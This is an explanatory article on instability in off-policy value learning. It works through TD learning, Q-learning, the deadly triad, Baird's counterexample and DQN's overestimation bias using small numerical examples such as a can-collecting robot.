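# Instability in off-policy value learning and the clipped objective of PPO

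## What are value learning, policy gradients and off-policy data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, using a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. Many of its methods predict how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. When a neural network learns these predictions from old data, they can become badly wrong, sometimes far exceeding any reward possible in the task. Other methods adjust the program's behaviour directly, and a single adjustment that goes too far can undo much of the earlier training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, is a method of this second kind. It collects fresh data for every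 round of training, and its objective removes the incentive for large changes. PPO's reputation for stability rests on both features, which serve different purposes.

### A robot with two battery levels

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state, meaning its situation at a given moment, is its battery charge, which is either high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, to go home and recharge. After each action it receives a number called the reward, which is 1 for each can and minus 3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

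The book leaves the other quantities as variables. Suppose that searching brings two cans and waiting brings a quarter of a can on average. Searching on a high battery leaves it high half the time and drains it to low the other half. Searching on a low battery leaves it low half the time. The other half, the battery dies, the robot gets the reward of minus 3 and no cans, and the rescuers charge the battery back to high. Waiting doesn't change the battery level. Recharging earns no reward and restores the battery to high.

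The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.5, a run that begins with rewards of 2, 0 and 2 has a return of 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, plus the discounted rewards from later steps. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the task never ends. A robot that earned 2 points on every step forever would have a return of 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4, so no return in this task can exceed 4.

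A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a robot might flip a coin between searching and waiting when its battery is high, and always recharge when it is low. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For this robot, the numbers are as follows.

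| Battery | Action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | search | 2.75 | 2 | +0.75 |
| High | wait | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Low | recharge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | wait | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Low | search | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

These values hang together through the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E( r + γ V(s′) )

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the policy's choices and the environment's responses. A state's value is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The low state leads to the high state with no reward, so its value is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the high state, searching gives 2 plus half of 1.5 (the average of the two states' values), or 2.75. Waiting gives 0.25 plus half of 2, or 1.25. The policy chooses between them by coin flip, so the high state's value is their average, 2.

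### Learning values from experience

Anyone who knows all the probabilities can simply solve the Bellman equation. A learning program usually doesn't know them and only observes what happens. One option, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until a run ends and move the estimate for each state towards the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step instead:

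V(s) ← V(s) + α ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) )

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The target is r + γ V(s′), and the bracketed difference between the target and the current estimate is the TD error.

The robot starts with both estimates at 0 and α = 0.5. It searches on a high battery, collects 2 points, and the battery drops to low. The target is 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, so V(high) moves from 0 to 1. Next it recharges and earns nothing. The target is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so V(low) moves from 0 to 0.25. The low state's estimate rose even though recharging earned nothing, because recharging leads to a state whose estimate is positive. Updating a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate is called bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto describe it as learning "a guess from a guess". The estimate for the high state was 1 when the true value is 2, and half of that error went into the target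 for the low state.

The halving is reassuring when the values are stored in a table. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for value iteration, the version of this procedure that uses known probabilities and updates every state in each round. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Bootstrapping also makes good use of scarce data. Sutton and Barto give an example with two states, A and B, and eight recorded runs. One run starts in A, moves to B without reward and ends without reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B is therefore worth about 3/4. The Monte Carlo method values A at 0, since the only run through A ended without reward. TD learning, applied to the eight runs repeatedly until it settles, values A at 3/4, since A led straight to B. If what happens next depends only on the present state, 3/4 is likely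 to predict future runs better. In practice TD methods have usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks with randomness, though Sutton and Barto note that nobody had proved this in general.

To choose actions, a program needs values for actions as well as states. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns them with this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

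The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, so the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the coin-flipping robot waits on a high battery and no can arrives. With the Q-values in the table, the Q-learning target is 0 + 0.5 × 2.75 = 1.375, because the best next action is to search. The target for the coin-flipping policy would be 0.5 × 2 = 1. The robot still chooses its actions by flipping coins, but the Q-learning update estimates the value of always taking the best action. With enough updates, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy (search when high, recharge when low), which are 3.2 for the high state and 1.6 for the low one. This convergence is proven for tables, provided that every state-action pair keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink suitably.

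Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning it learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. An on-policy method learns about the policy that is producing the data. Sutton and Barto show the difference on a small grid where an agent walks from start to goal beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and takes a random action one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off during training. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, builds its target from the next action the agent takes, including random ones. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

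### Neural networks and the replay buffer

The robot's table has five entries. If the robot had a camera instead of a battery gauge, a table would be impractical. Sutton and Barto point out that there are more possible camera images than atoms in the universe, so the program would almost never see the same state twice. To generalise from similar states, it needs function approximation, which means using a model with shared parameters instead of separate table entries. Today the model is usually a neural network. Because it has far fewer parameters than there are states, an update for one state shifts the estimates of many others, and making one estimate more accurate generally makes some others less accurate. This matters for bootstrapping because correcting V(high) in a network, unlike in the robot's table, may also change V(low), which is part of the target for V(high).

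Deep Q-learning trains a neural network with the Q-learning target. The standard example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind developed on Atari video games. DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly during training. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

Suppose the robot once searched on a low battery, lost 3 points and ended up recharged. Early in training, with all estimates at 0, that record gives a target of −3. Later, when the estimate for the best action in the high state has reached 3.2, the same record gives −3 + 0.5 × 3.2 = −1.4, a better target, and the robot did not have to be rescued again. The record stays useful because it describes how the environment responded to an action, and that response does not depend on which policy chose the action. Off-policy methods need less data because they can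 use one hard-to-collect real-world step in many updates. Sampling records at random also mixes experience from different times, which suits neural network training better than a stream of nearly identical consecutive moments.

However, the network now learns from data collected by a mixture of old policies. Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are each useful, but combining all three can make value estimates diverge. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

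### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy-gradient method leaves out the step of picking the action with the highest estimated value. The policy itself is a neural network with adjustable parameters, and training moves those parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return. The usual estimate of that direction is:

gradient ≈ average of ∇ log π(a|s) × A(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The first factor points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The advantage scales the step and reverses its direction if the action was worse than average.

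In the robot example, one parameter θ can control the probability p of searching on a high battery through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 gives the coin-flip policy. At θ = 0, the slope of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for a search and −p = −0.5 for a wait. Multiplying each slope by the action's advantage gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for a search and −0.5 × −0.75 = 0.375 for a wait. Both samples increase θ, and a step of size 1 raises the probability of searching from 0.5 to about 0.59.

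Using Q-values in place of advantages gives the same average, but the individual samples are 1.375 and −0.625, so the estimate from a small batch could easily point the wrong way. Subtracting V(s) removes that noise and leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Noise is still a persistent weakness of policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE, the classic version from 1992, tends to learn slowly because the whole observed returns it uses are noisy. However, Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy, while Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee under function approximation.

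The average in the formula runs over states and actions that the current policy produces, so data from an older policy give the wrong answer. Suppose training has raised the robot's probability of searching to 0.9, and someone reuses the batch collected when it chose by coin flip. Each search in that batch contributes 0.1 × 0.75 and each wait −0.9 × −0.75. Half the batch is searches and half is waits, so the average is again 0.375, while the true slope is about 0.12. The old batch would give 0.375 at any value of p, even when there is almost nothing left to gain. Weighting each sample by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's (1.8 for searches, 0.2 for waits) lowers the estimate to 0.135. The remaining error arises because the advantages are still those of the old policy. When the two policies differ a lot, the weights can become huge and the estimate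 very noisy, so the basic method uses each batch for one update and then discards it.

Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a value function, the critic, alongside the policy, the actor. The simplest version uses the TD error in place of the advantage. When the robot searches and the battery drops to low, the TD error is 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = 0.5. When the battery stays high, it is 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.75, exactly the advantage of searching. The match is exact only because the critic's values are correct; errors in its values carry over to the policy. Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for value functions that bootstrap, while Murphy uses it for any learned value function that helps to train a policy, which is convenient.

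### Sorting the methods

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the conventional division, in which most methods either estimate the optimal action values by TD learning or improve a policy by policy gradients, and actor-critic methods do both. For studying stability, it is more useful to classify methods by what they learn and which policy generated their data.

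| Family | What it learns | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning (DQN) | A Q-function; the policy takes the action with the highest estimate | Older policies', from a replay buffer |
| Off-policy hybrids (DDPG, SAC) | A Q-function, and a policy that learns from it | Older policies', from a replay buffer |
| On-policy policy gradients (PPO) | A policy, usually with a value function of states | The current policy's |

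The common labels "value-based" and "policy-based" don't separate methods by whether they learn values from off-policy data. Murphy's table of methods puts PPO under "policy-based" together with the hybrids DDPG and SAC, which depend on a Q-function trained from replayed data much as DQN does. PPO also learns a value function, and it usually bootstraps, building its advantage estimates from TD errors like the robot's above. Unlike the critics in DDPG and SAC, though, PPO's critic estimates the values of the policy that has just produced its training data.

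"Instability" here can mean either that value estimates grow far beyond any possible return or that a policy update is too large. In the robot's task, no return exceeds 4, but the Q-learning update doesn't enforce that limit, so the estimate for the high state could reach 40. Bootstrapped targets can then spread the error to every state that leads there. A policy update can be too large even when every value estimate is accurate. It can change the policy so much that the batch no longer gives the right gradient, and the worse policy then collects the next batch. PPO's clipped objective addresses oversized policy updates. Whether PPO also avoids runaway value estimates depends mostly on how it trains its critic.

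## Why can off-policy value learning diverge?

Off-policy value learning can diverge when a program keeps moving one estimate towards a second (bootstrapping), both estimates depend on the same parameters (function approximation), and the data rarely lead the program to correct the second (off-policy data). Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Divergence can occur with only two states and one adjustable parameter, even without noise, a large step size or a neural network.

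### Two states and one weight

In an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), a first state always leads to a second. Suppose the second state repeats with probability 0.9, and otherwise the run ends. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The program has a single weight, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so setting w to 0 gives exactly the right values.

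For a model with weights, the TD update is:

w ← w + α × TD error × slope

The slope is how much a state's estimate rises when w rises by 1, so it is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 10, the estimates are 10 and 20. An update to the first state has a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so w rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.8. The second estimate also depends on w, so it rises to 21.6, which raises the target to 19.44. The gap between the first estimate and its target therefore grows from 8 to 8.64. In a table, the second estimate would stay at 20, and repeated updates would bring the first to 18.

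Each update to the first state changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, which is 8% of w with these numbers. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w grows for any γ above 0.5.

Updates to the second state move w in the opposite direction. That state's average target is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2w = 1.62w and its estimate is 2w, so the error is −0.38w. Multiplying by the slope of 2 gives −0.76w. Whether w grows or shrinks therefore depends on how often the program updates each state.

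| Updates in one round | From the first state | From the second state | Sum | Change in w (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state only | +0.8w | none | +0.8w | +8% |
| Each state once | +0.8w | −0.76w | +0.04w | +0.4% |
| As often as real runs visit them (1 and 10) | +0.8w | −7.6w | −6.8w | −68% |

A real run visits the first state once and spends ten steps in the second on average, so updating in proportion to visits drives w to zero. Updating the two states equally makes w diverge, but barely, growing by about 5% a round with γ at 0.99. About 1.05 updates to the second state for each update to the first would stop the growth, and so would a γ below 0.89.

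Off-policy data can produce such a lopsided mix without anyone choosing it. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give a version that never ends and has two actions. Left leads to the first state and right leads to the second. The program estimates the value of always going right, but the policy that collects the data goes left or right with equal probability. To correct for this, the program multiplies each update by an importance ratio, the target policy's probability of the action divided by the data-collecting policy's. The ratio is 2 for a right move and 0 for a left move. With w = 10, a right move from the first state adds 1.6 to w, and a right move from the second subtracts 0.8. The data-collecting policy spends half its time in each state, so w rises on average.

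A program that always went right would enter the second state once and stay there, so nearly all its updates would lower w. The importance ratios correct for the choice of action but not for how often the program visits each state, which still depends on the coin flips. Each left move takes the program out of the second state without an update, and the next right move from the first state raises w again.

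### The general condition for linear models

In a linear model, each state has a list of features φ(s) and its estimate is the sum of the features times the weights. The average TD update then has the form:

w ← w + α (b − A w)

Here b contains the reward terms, and A is the average of φ(s) (φ(s) − γ φ(s′))ᵀ over the transitions in the data. With a single weight, A is a number. In the two-state example, A is −0.8 when the program updates only the first state, −0.02 when it updates both equally often, and about +0.62 when it updates each state in proportion to actual visits. When A is negative, the update multiplies w by more than 1.

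With many weights, A is a matrix, and the requirement that A be positive becomes the requirement that A be positive definite, which means that yᵀAy is positive for every non-zero vector y. If A is positive definite, the average update is stable for small enough step sizes, meaning that the weights converge to the same values from any starting point.

On-policy data guarantee that A is positive definite. Sutton and colleagues prove this by taking how often the program updates each state and subtracting γ times how often that state appears as the next state in a target. If the difference is never negative, and the features aren't redundant, A is positive definite. In on-policy data the two frequencies are equal in the long run, because the program updates each state it arrives in before leaving it. The difference is therefore (1 − γ) times the visit frequency, which is always positive.

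In the two-state example, a real run updates the second state ten times and uses it as a next state ten times, so the count is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Under equal updating, the program updates the second state once and uses it as a next state 1.9 times on average, so the count is 1 − 0.9 × 1.9 = −0.71 and the stability guarantee no longer holds. However, some mixes with a negative count are still stable.

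Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 when its updates follow an actual trajectory of the policy, and that it can diverge when states are sampled at frequencies unrelated to the policy's behaviour. Their argument splits learning into two operations. The first replaces every estimate with its bootstrapped target, which brings the estimates closer to the true values when errors are weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The second fits the model to those targets as closely as possible, which never increases the distance between two sets of values when errors are weighted by how often each state appears in the data. The combined operation therefore shrinks distances if the two weightings agree, but if they differ, the fit can increase distances by more than the first operation reduced them.

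In the two-state example, the targets are 1.8w and 1.62w, and no single weight can match both. With equal emphasis on the two states, the best fit is a new weight of 1.008w, slightly further from zero than before. With ten times the emphasis on the second state, the best fit is 0.83w, which is closer to zero.

### Baird's counterexample

Divergence can also occur in models less crude than two values sharing one weight, as Leemon Baird showed with a counterexample published in 1995. The version most researchers use today has seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The data-collecting policy chooses the action that leads to the seventh state one time in seven, so it visits all the states equally often. The target policy always chooses that action. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99.

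The model has eight weights, one for each of the seven states and one that all the states share. The estimate for each of the six outer states is the shared weight plus twice the state's own weight. The estimate for the seventh state is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. This model can represent any values for the seven states, including the correct values, which are all zero.

*High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) starts learning from the usual point, with every weight at 1 except the seventh state's own, which is 10. The outer states have estimates of 3 and the seventh has an estimate of 12. The target for each outer state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so its error is 8.88. Updates from the six outer states each raise the shared weight by 8.88 times the step size, while an update from the seventh state, whose target is also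 11.88, lowers it by only 0.24 times the step size. The shared weight counts double in the seventh state's estimate, so the target for the outer states rises faster than their estimates, and their errors grow.

Baird's example therefore rules out both a lack of capacity and unlucky sampling, since the weights diverge even if every update uses exact averages. Baird found the same behaviour in Q-learning with a linear model. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) attributes the divergence in Baird's example to the data containing too little of the seventh state, where the target policy would spend nearly all its time.

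### Taking away one ingredient at a time

Without function approximation, the program must store its values in a table. Q-learning converges in that case, but a table is impractical for large problems. Models with shared parameters also avoid divergence if they only average over targets they have seen. Sutton and colleagues doubt that a program could use such models without storing many of its training examples, and storing them would remove the main advantage of a compact model.

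Without bootstrapping, the target is the return that followed. In the two-state example that return is always zero, so an update to either state shrinks w and the mix of updates no longer matters. However, Monte Carlo methods, which use this target, learn more slowly.

A compromise is to add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. If the program updates only the first state, the one-step target is 1.8w, so w grows. The n-step target is 0.9ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 2w, because γ applies n times and the run must continue through n − 1 repeats, each with probability 0.9. For n = 4 this is about 0.96w, so w shrinks. However, *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that multi-step targets don't make A positive definite in general.

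Without off-policy data, the guarantee from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this to explain why TD-Gammon succeeded while the same kind of learning failed on Baird's far simpler problem. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in the early 1990s, used bootstrapping and a neural network and became one of the best players in the world. It learned about the policy that was playing its games, so its data was on-policy. But giving up off-policy data means giving up Q-learning, along with most of the value of historical records, demonstrations and replay buffers.

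The survey adds that any two of the three ingredients are safe together. This is a fair rule of thumb, but the proof covers only linear models. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also built a nonlinear model with which on-policy TD learning diverges, though they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017) gives another exception, in which the program blends targets of different lengths and varies the blend from state to state.

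The proof also assumes a fixed policy, but a program that is learning to act keeps changing its policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon) studies this case for Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, and shows that the weights may oscillate forever but stay within a bounded region.

### Target networks and extra parameters

DQN and many later methods keep all three ingredients and add a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that they use to compute the training targets. The copy delays the feedback in the two-state example. If the program updates only the first state and refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w settles at 1.8 times its old value before each refresh. After 1,000 updates it has grown about 360-fold, compared with about 10³³-fold without the copy. As van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out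 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, w still diverges. The copying period only affects how fast. w also diverges if the program updates both states equally, since each refresh then multiplies it by up to 1.008.

A target network can prevent divergence when the model is flexible enough. On Baird's counterexample, *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* reports that learning diverges when the program refreshes the target network every 1, 5 or 10 updates, but converges with less frequent refreshes and suitable settings. This is likely because the eight weights can fit all seven targets exactly. If the program fits them before each refresh, it is in effect running value iteration on a table, which converges. In the two-state example, the single weight can never fit both targets, however long the program waits between refreshes.

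Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that adding one learnable parameter can stop the two-state example from diverging. They change the estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and TD learning adjusts both w and u, starting from u = 0 and updating the two states equally often. The values first grow as if they were diverging, then fall and settle at zero.

This happens because u also rises, which reduces the ratio between the two estimates. The second estimate is twice the first at u = 0 but only one and a half times the first at u = 1. With γ = 0.9, the average update starts to shrink w once u passes about 0.3. Whether an extra weight prevents divergence depends on the details, and Baird's model diverges even though it has more weights than states.

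### Methods with a proof of stability

TD learning resembles gradient descent on the squared TD error, except that it treats the target as fixed. In the first of the two states, the error is 0.8w, so raising w increases the error. True gradient descent accounts for how the target changes with w and lowers w by α × 0.8 × 0.8w, or 6.4% per update, while TD learning raises it by 8%.

Baird proposed methods of this kind, called residual algorithms, in the same 1995 paper as the counterexample. If transitions are random, these methods need two independent samples of what follows the same state, which a simulator can supply but the real world usually can't. They also learn slowly and can converge to different values than TD learning does.

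Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and several colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, avoid the double sample. They minimise only the part of the error that the model's features can express, and they keep a second set of weights, h, that learns to predict the TD error from the features. One of them, TDC (TD with gradient correction), has these updates:

h ← h + β (δ − h·φ) φ

w ← w + α (δ φ − γ φ′ (h·φ))

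Here δ is the TD error, φ and φ′ are the features of the current and next state, and β is a second step size. With off-policy data, the program multiplies both updates by the importance ratio. If it updates only the first of the two states, h settles at 0.8w. The correction term is then 0.9 × 2 × 0.8w = 1.44w, and the update to w is 0.8w − 1.44w = −0.64w, which gives the same 6.4% decrease as true gradient descent.

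TDC works on Baird's example, but slowly for a problem with seven states whose correct values are all zero. In the 2023 comparison of sample complexities, it brought the error below 0.01 after 100,000 steps, while off-policy TD diverged. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) finds that the choice of step sizes is critical for such methods and proposes a more robust variant. The method in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) oscillates on Baird's example.

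Sutton, Mahmood and White's emphatic TD takes a different approach and keeps the ordinary TD update. It multiplies each update by a running number F, which shows how much the target policy would have used the current state:

F ← γ × (previous importance ratio) × F + 1

In a two-state example with left and right moves, emphatic TD changes the average emphasis on the two states from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 9.5. This raises A from −0.2 to +3.4, which makes learning stable. Emphatic TD needs only one set of weights and one step size, and its average update is provably stable for any off-policy data that cover the target policy's actions.

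Its weakness is high variance, because F contains products of importance ratios. In Baird's example, the ratio is 7 when the program takes the target policy's action and 0 otherwise. Five such actions in a row happen about once in 17,000 tries, and they raise F from 1 to more than 18,000. The average update is stable, but individual runs fluctuate so much that the method has little practical use on this problem.

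Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gradient-TD methods settle at the point where TD learning's average update is zero. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) describes a two-state off-policy example from Zico Kolter in which the value estimates at that point can be arbitrarily poor if the model can't represent the true values exactly.

These drawbacks help to explain why most practitioners use other methods. In 2018 van Hasselt and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly not extended the stable methods to nonlinear models and that few people had adopted them. Gradient-TD needs a second set of weights and a second step size that depends on the problem. Ordinary TD learning is simpler and, as *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) observes, works well in many settings. Research on stable methods has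 continued, and *Breaking the deadly triad in reinforcement learning* (Zhang, 2022) develops several more, some of which use target networks, and gives theoretical guarantees for them.

### From "can diverge" to "will diverge"

The theory of the deadly triad shows that no general guarantee exists, but it doesn't show that a typical off-policy learner fails. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that A stays positive definite if the data's state frequencies are close enough to the target policy's. In the two-state example, the target policy's ratio is ten updates to the second state for each update to the first, but any ratio above 1.05 keeps A positive definite. The 2025 paper on reversible chains, in which every transition is as common in one direction as in the other over the long run, proves that ordinary off-policy TD converges on them under certain conditions.

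When A has a negative eigenvalue, the failure is systematic. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives another two-state example in which zero is both the true value and a fixed point of the average update. Any other starting weight moves away from zero exponentially, so more data or a smaller step size won't help. The note also cites experiments in which neural networks diverged in the same way, even after some pre-training of their features.

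For a deep network there is no fixed matrix A to check, because the features change during training, and so does the mix of data as new experience enters the replay buffer and the policy changes. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who call the linear examples of divergence typically contrived, therefore tested DQN variants on Atari games. Value estimates often exceeded any possible return, but none grew without bound.

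## How unstable is deep Q-learning in practice?

DQN and its variants learned to play many Atari games well despite the deadly triad, but their value estimates are often wrong and sometimes absurdly large or small. The size of the error depends mostly on how the program computes its targets, how many real rewards it adds up before bootstrapping, and how many times it trains on the same data.

### What DQN adds to Q-learning

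DQN takes the last four frames of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each joystick action. After early exploration, it plays a random action 10% of the time and otherwise plays the action with the highest value. It trains on batches of 32 transitions, sampled at random from a replay buffer of the latest million. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) reported in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that DQN beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

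Besides reusing data and breaking up runs of similar frames, the buffer protects against a feedback loop between the policy and its data. Suppose the highest-valued action is to move left, so most new data come from the left side of the screen. If an update makes moving right the highest-valued action, most new data will come from the right side, and the network will train on states it has barely seen. Mnih and colleagues warned that such a loop could trap the parameters in a poor solution or make them diverge. A buffer of a million transitions changes slowly, which weakens the loop. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports a severe drop in performance without replay.

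Replay is meant to remove one source of instability, but it only works with an off-policy method, and off-policy learning is another known source. Mnih and colleagues gave this requirement as their reason for choosing Q-learning.

DeepMind's 2013 algorithm computes its targets with the current network. Consecutive frames look almost alike, so raising the estimate for one frame tends to raise its own target, much as in the two-state example. The 2015 version, which DeepMind tested on 49 games, computes targets with a copy of the network that is updated every 10,000 steps. The targets stay fixed between updates, so training during that time is an ordinary regression problem.

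DQN also replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate suits games with very different scoring. With these rewards and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Any estimate above 100 is therefore impossible, even if the game's true values are unknown.

### Overestimation bias

The maximum in the Q-learning target also causes overestimation. Suppose that four actions in some state are all worth 10, and that the network's estimates are 9.4, 10.3, 9.7 and 10.6. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses their maximum, 10.6, and so overvalues the state by 0.6. Low estimates don't cancel this error, because the maximum ignores them.

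If the estimates for m actions have independent errors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the average excess is the mean of the largest error, (m − 1)/(m + 1). This follows because the largest error is below x only if all m errors are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)ᵐ. The average excess is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for eighteen, the most actions in any of the first seven Atari games.

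Bootstrapping then carries the excess back to earlier states. If every state had four equally good actions with errors of this kind, each estimate would include the excess from the next state plus a new one. The bias b would settle where b = 0.99 × (b + 0.6), which gives 59.4. Errors of at most 1 in each estimate would therefore lead to an average error of about 59, when no return exceeds 100.

Q-learning can overestimate values even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but not all correct, with a mean squared error of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example with four estimates, C is 0.225, so the largest must be too high by at least 0.27. They also fitted polynomials to noise-free values at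 a few sampled states, using different samples for each of ten actions. The maximum over the ten curves was too high almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but overestimated even more between them, so a larger network doesn't necessarily prevent overestimation.

Overestimating every value by the same amount would be harmless because it wouldn't change which action looks best. In practice, the errors vary between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting wrong rankings to earlier states.

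### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and a second set to value it. Suppose a second network, with independent errors, values the four actions at 10.2, 9.5, 10.4 and 9.9. The first network picks the fourth action, and the second values it at 9.9. Over many cases the average error is zero, because an action that the first set overestimates is no more likely than the others to be overestimated by the second. If the actions differ in true value, the method tends to underestimate the highest value, because it sometimes picks a worse action and then values it correctly on average.

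Double DQN avoids the expense of a second learner by reusing the target network:

target = r + γ Q_copy(s′, the action with the highest Q_current(s′, a′))

Double DQN's two networks are not independent, since one is an old copy of the other. Right after each refresh they are identical, so Double DQN is then the same as ordinary Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) accordingly describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy for overestimation bias.

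To measure overestimation, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared the networks' value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained policies earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its estimates rose sharply while its scores fell. With the same settings, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns. Double DQN also raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional human tester. Compared with DQN, it raised the score from 70% to 180% in Asterix but lowered it from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

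"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" concluded that overestimation caused the instability, rather than the known problems of combining off-policy learning with function approximation. The experiment doesn't quite support this. Double DQN removes most of the overestimation but still combines off-policy learning, function approximation and bootstrapping, so overestimation could have started the instability and that combination could have amplified it. In a table, errors of at most 1 can't raise the estimates by more than 99 with a discount of 0.99, however many actions there are, so estimates in the millions need either enormous errors or feedback through shared parameters.

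### The 2018 survey of Atari runs

In their 2018 study of the deadly triad, van Hasselt and colleagues varied each ingredient separately. They combined four kinds of target, three bootstrap lengths (1, 3 and 10 steps), four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer, for 336 settings in total. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, for a total of about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames each. In each run they tracked the largest absolute value estimate. They called any estimate above 100 soft divergence, because clipped rewards make true values that large impossible.

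No run diverged without bound, meaning that no estimate grew beyond what the computer could represent. Estimates often climbed past a million but then typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaved the same way after the researchers gave it an extra parameter.

The four targets differ in which network picks the next action and which one supplies its value.

| Target | Picks the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
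|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | copy | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | copy | copy | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | current network | copy | about 10% |

The 61% is for plain Q-learning without a target network, whereas DeepMind's 2015 DQN used one. Inverse double Q-learning, which reduces the overestimation but still takes its values from the network being updated, roughly halved the rate. Target Q-learning, which keeps the full overestimation bias and only slows the feedback, lowered it further. So the feedback mattered at least as much as the bias in these runs, contrary to the 2015 conclusion.

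Bootstrapping less reduced soft divergence the most. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets. The direction of this effect agrees with the linear theory.

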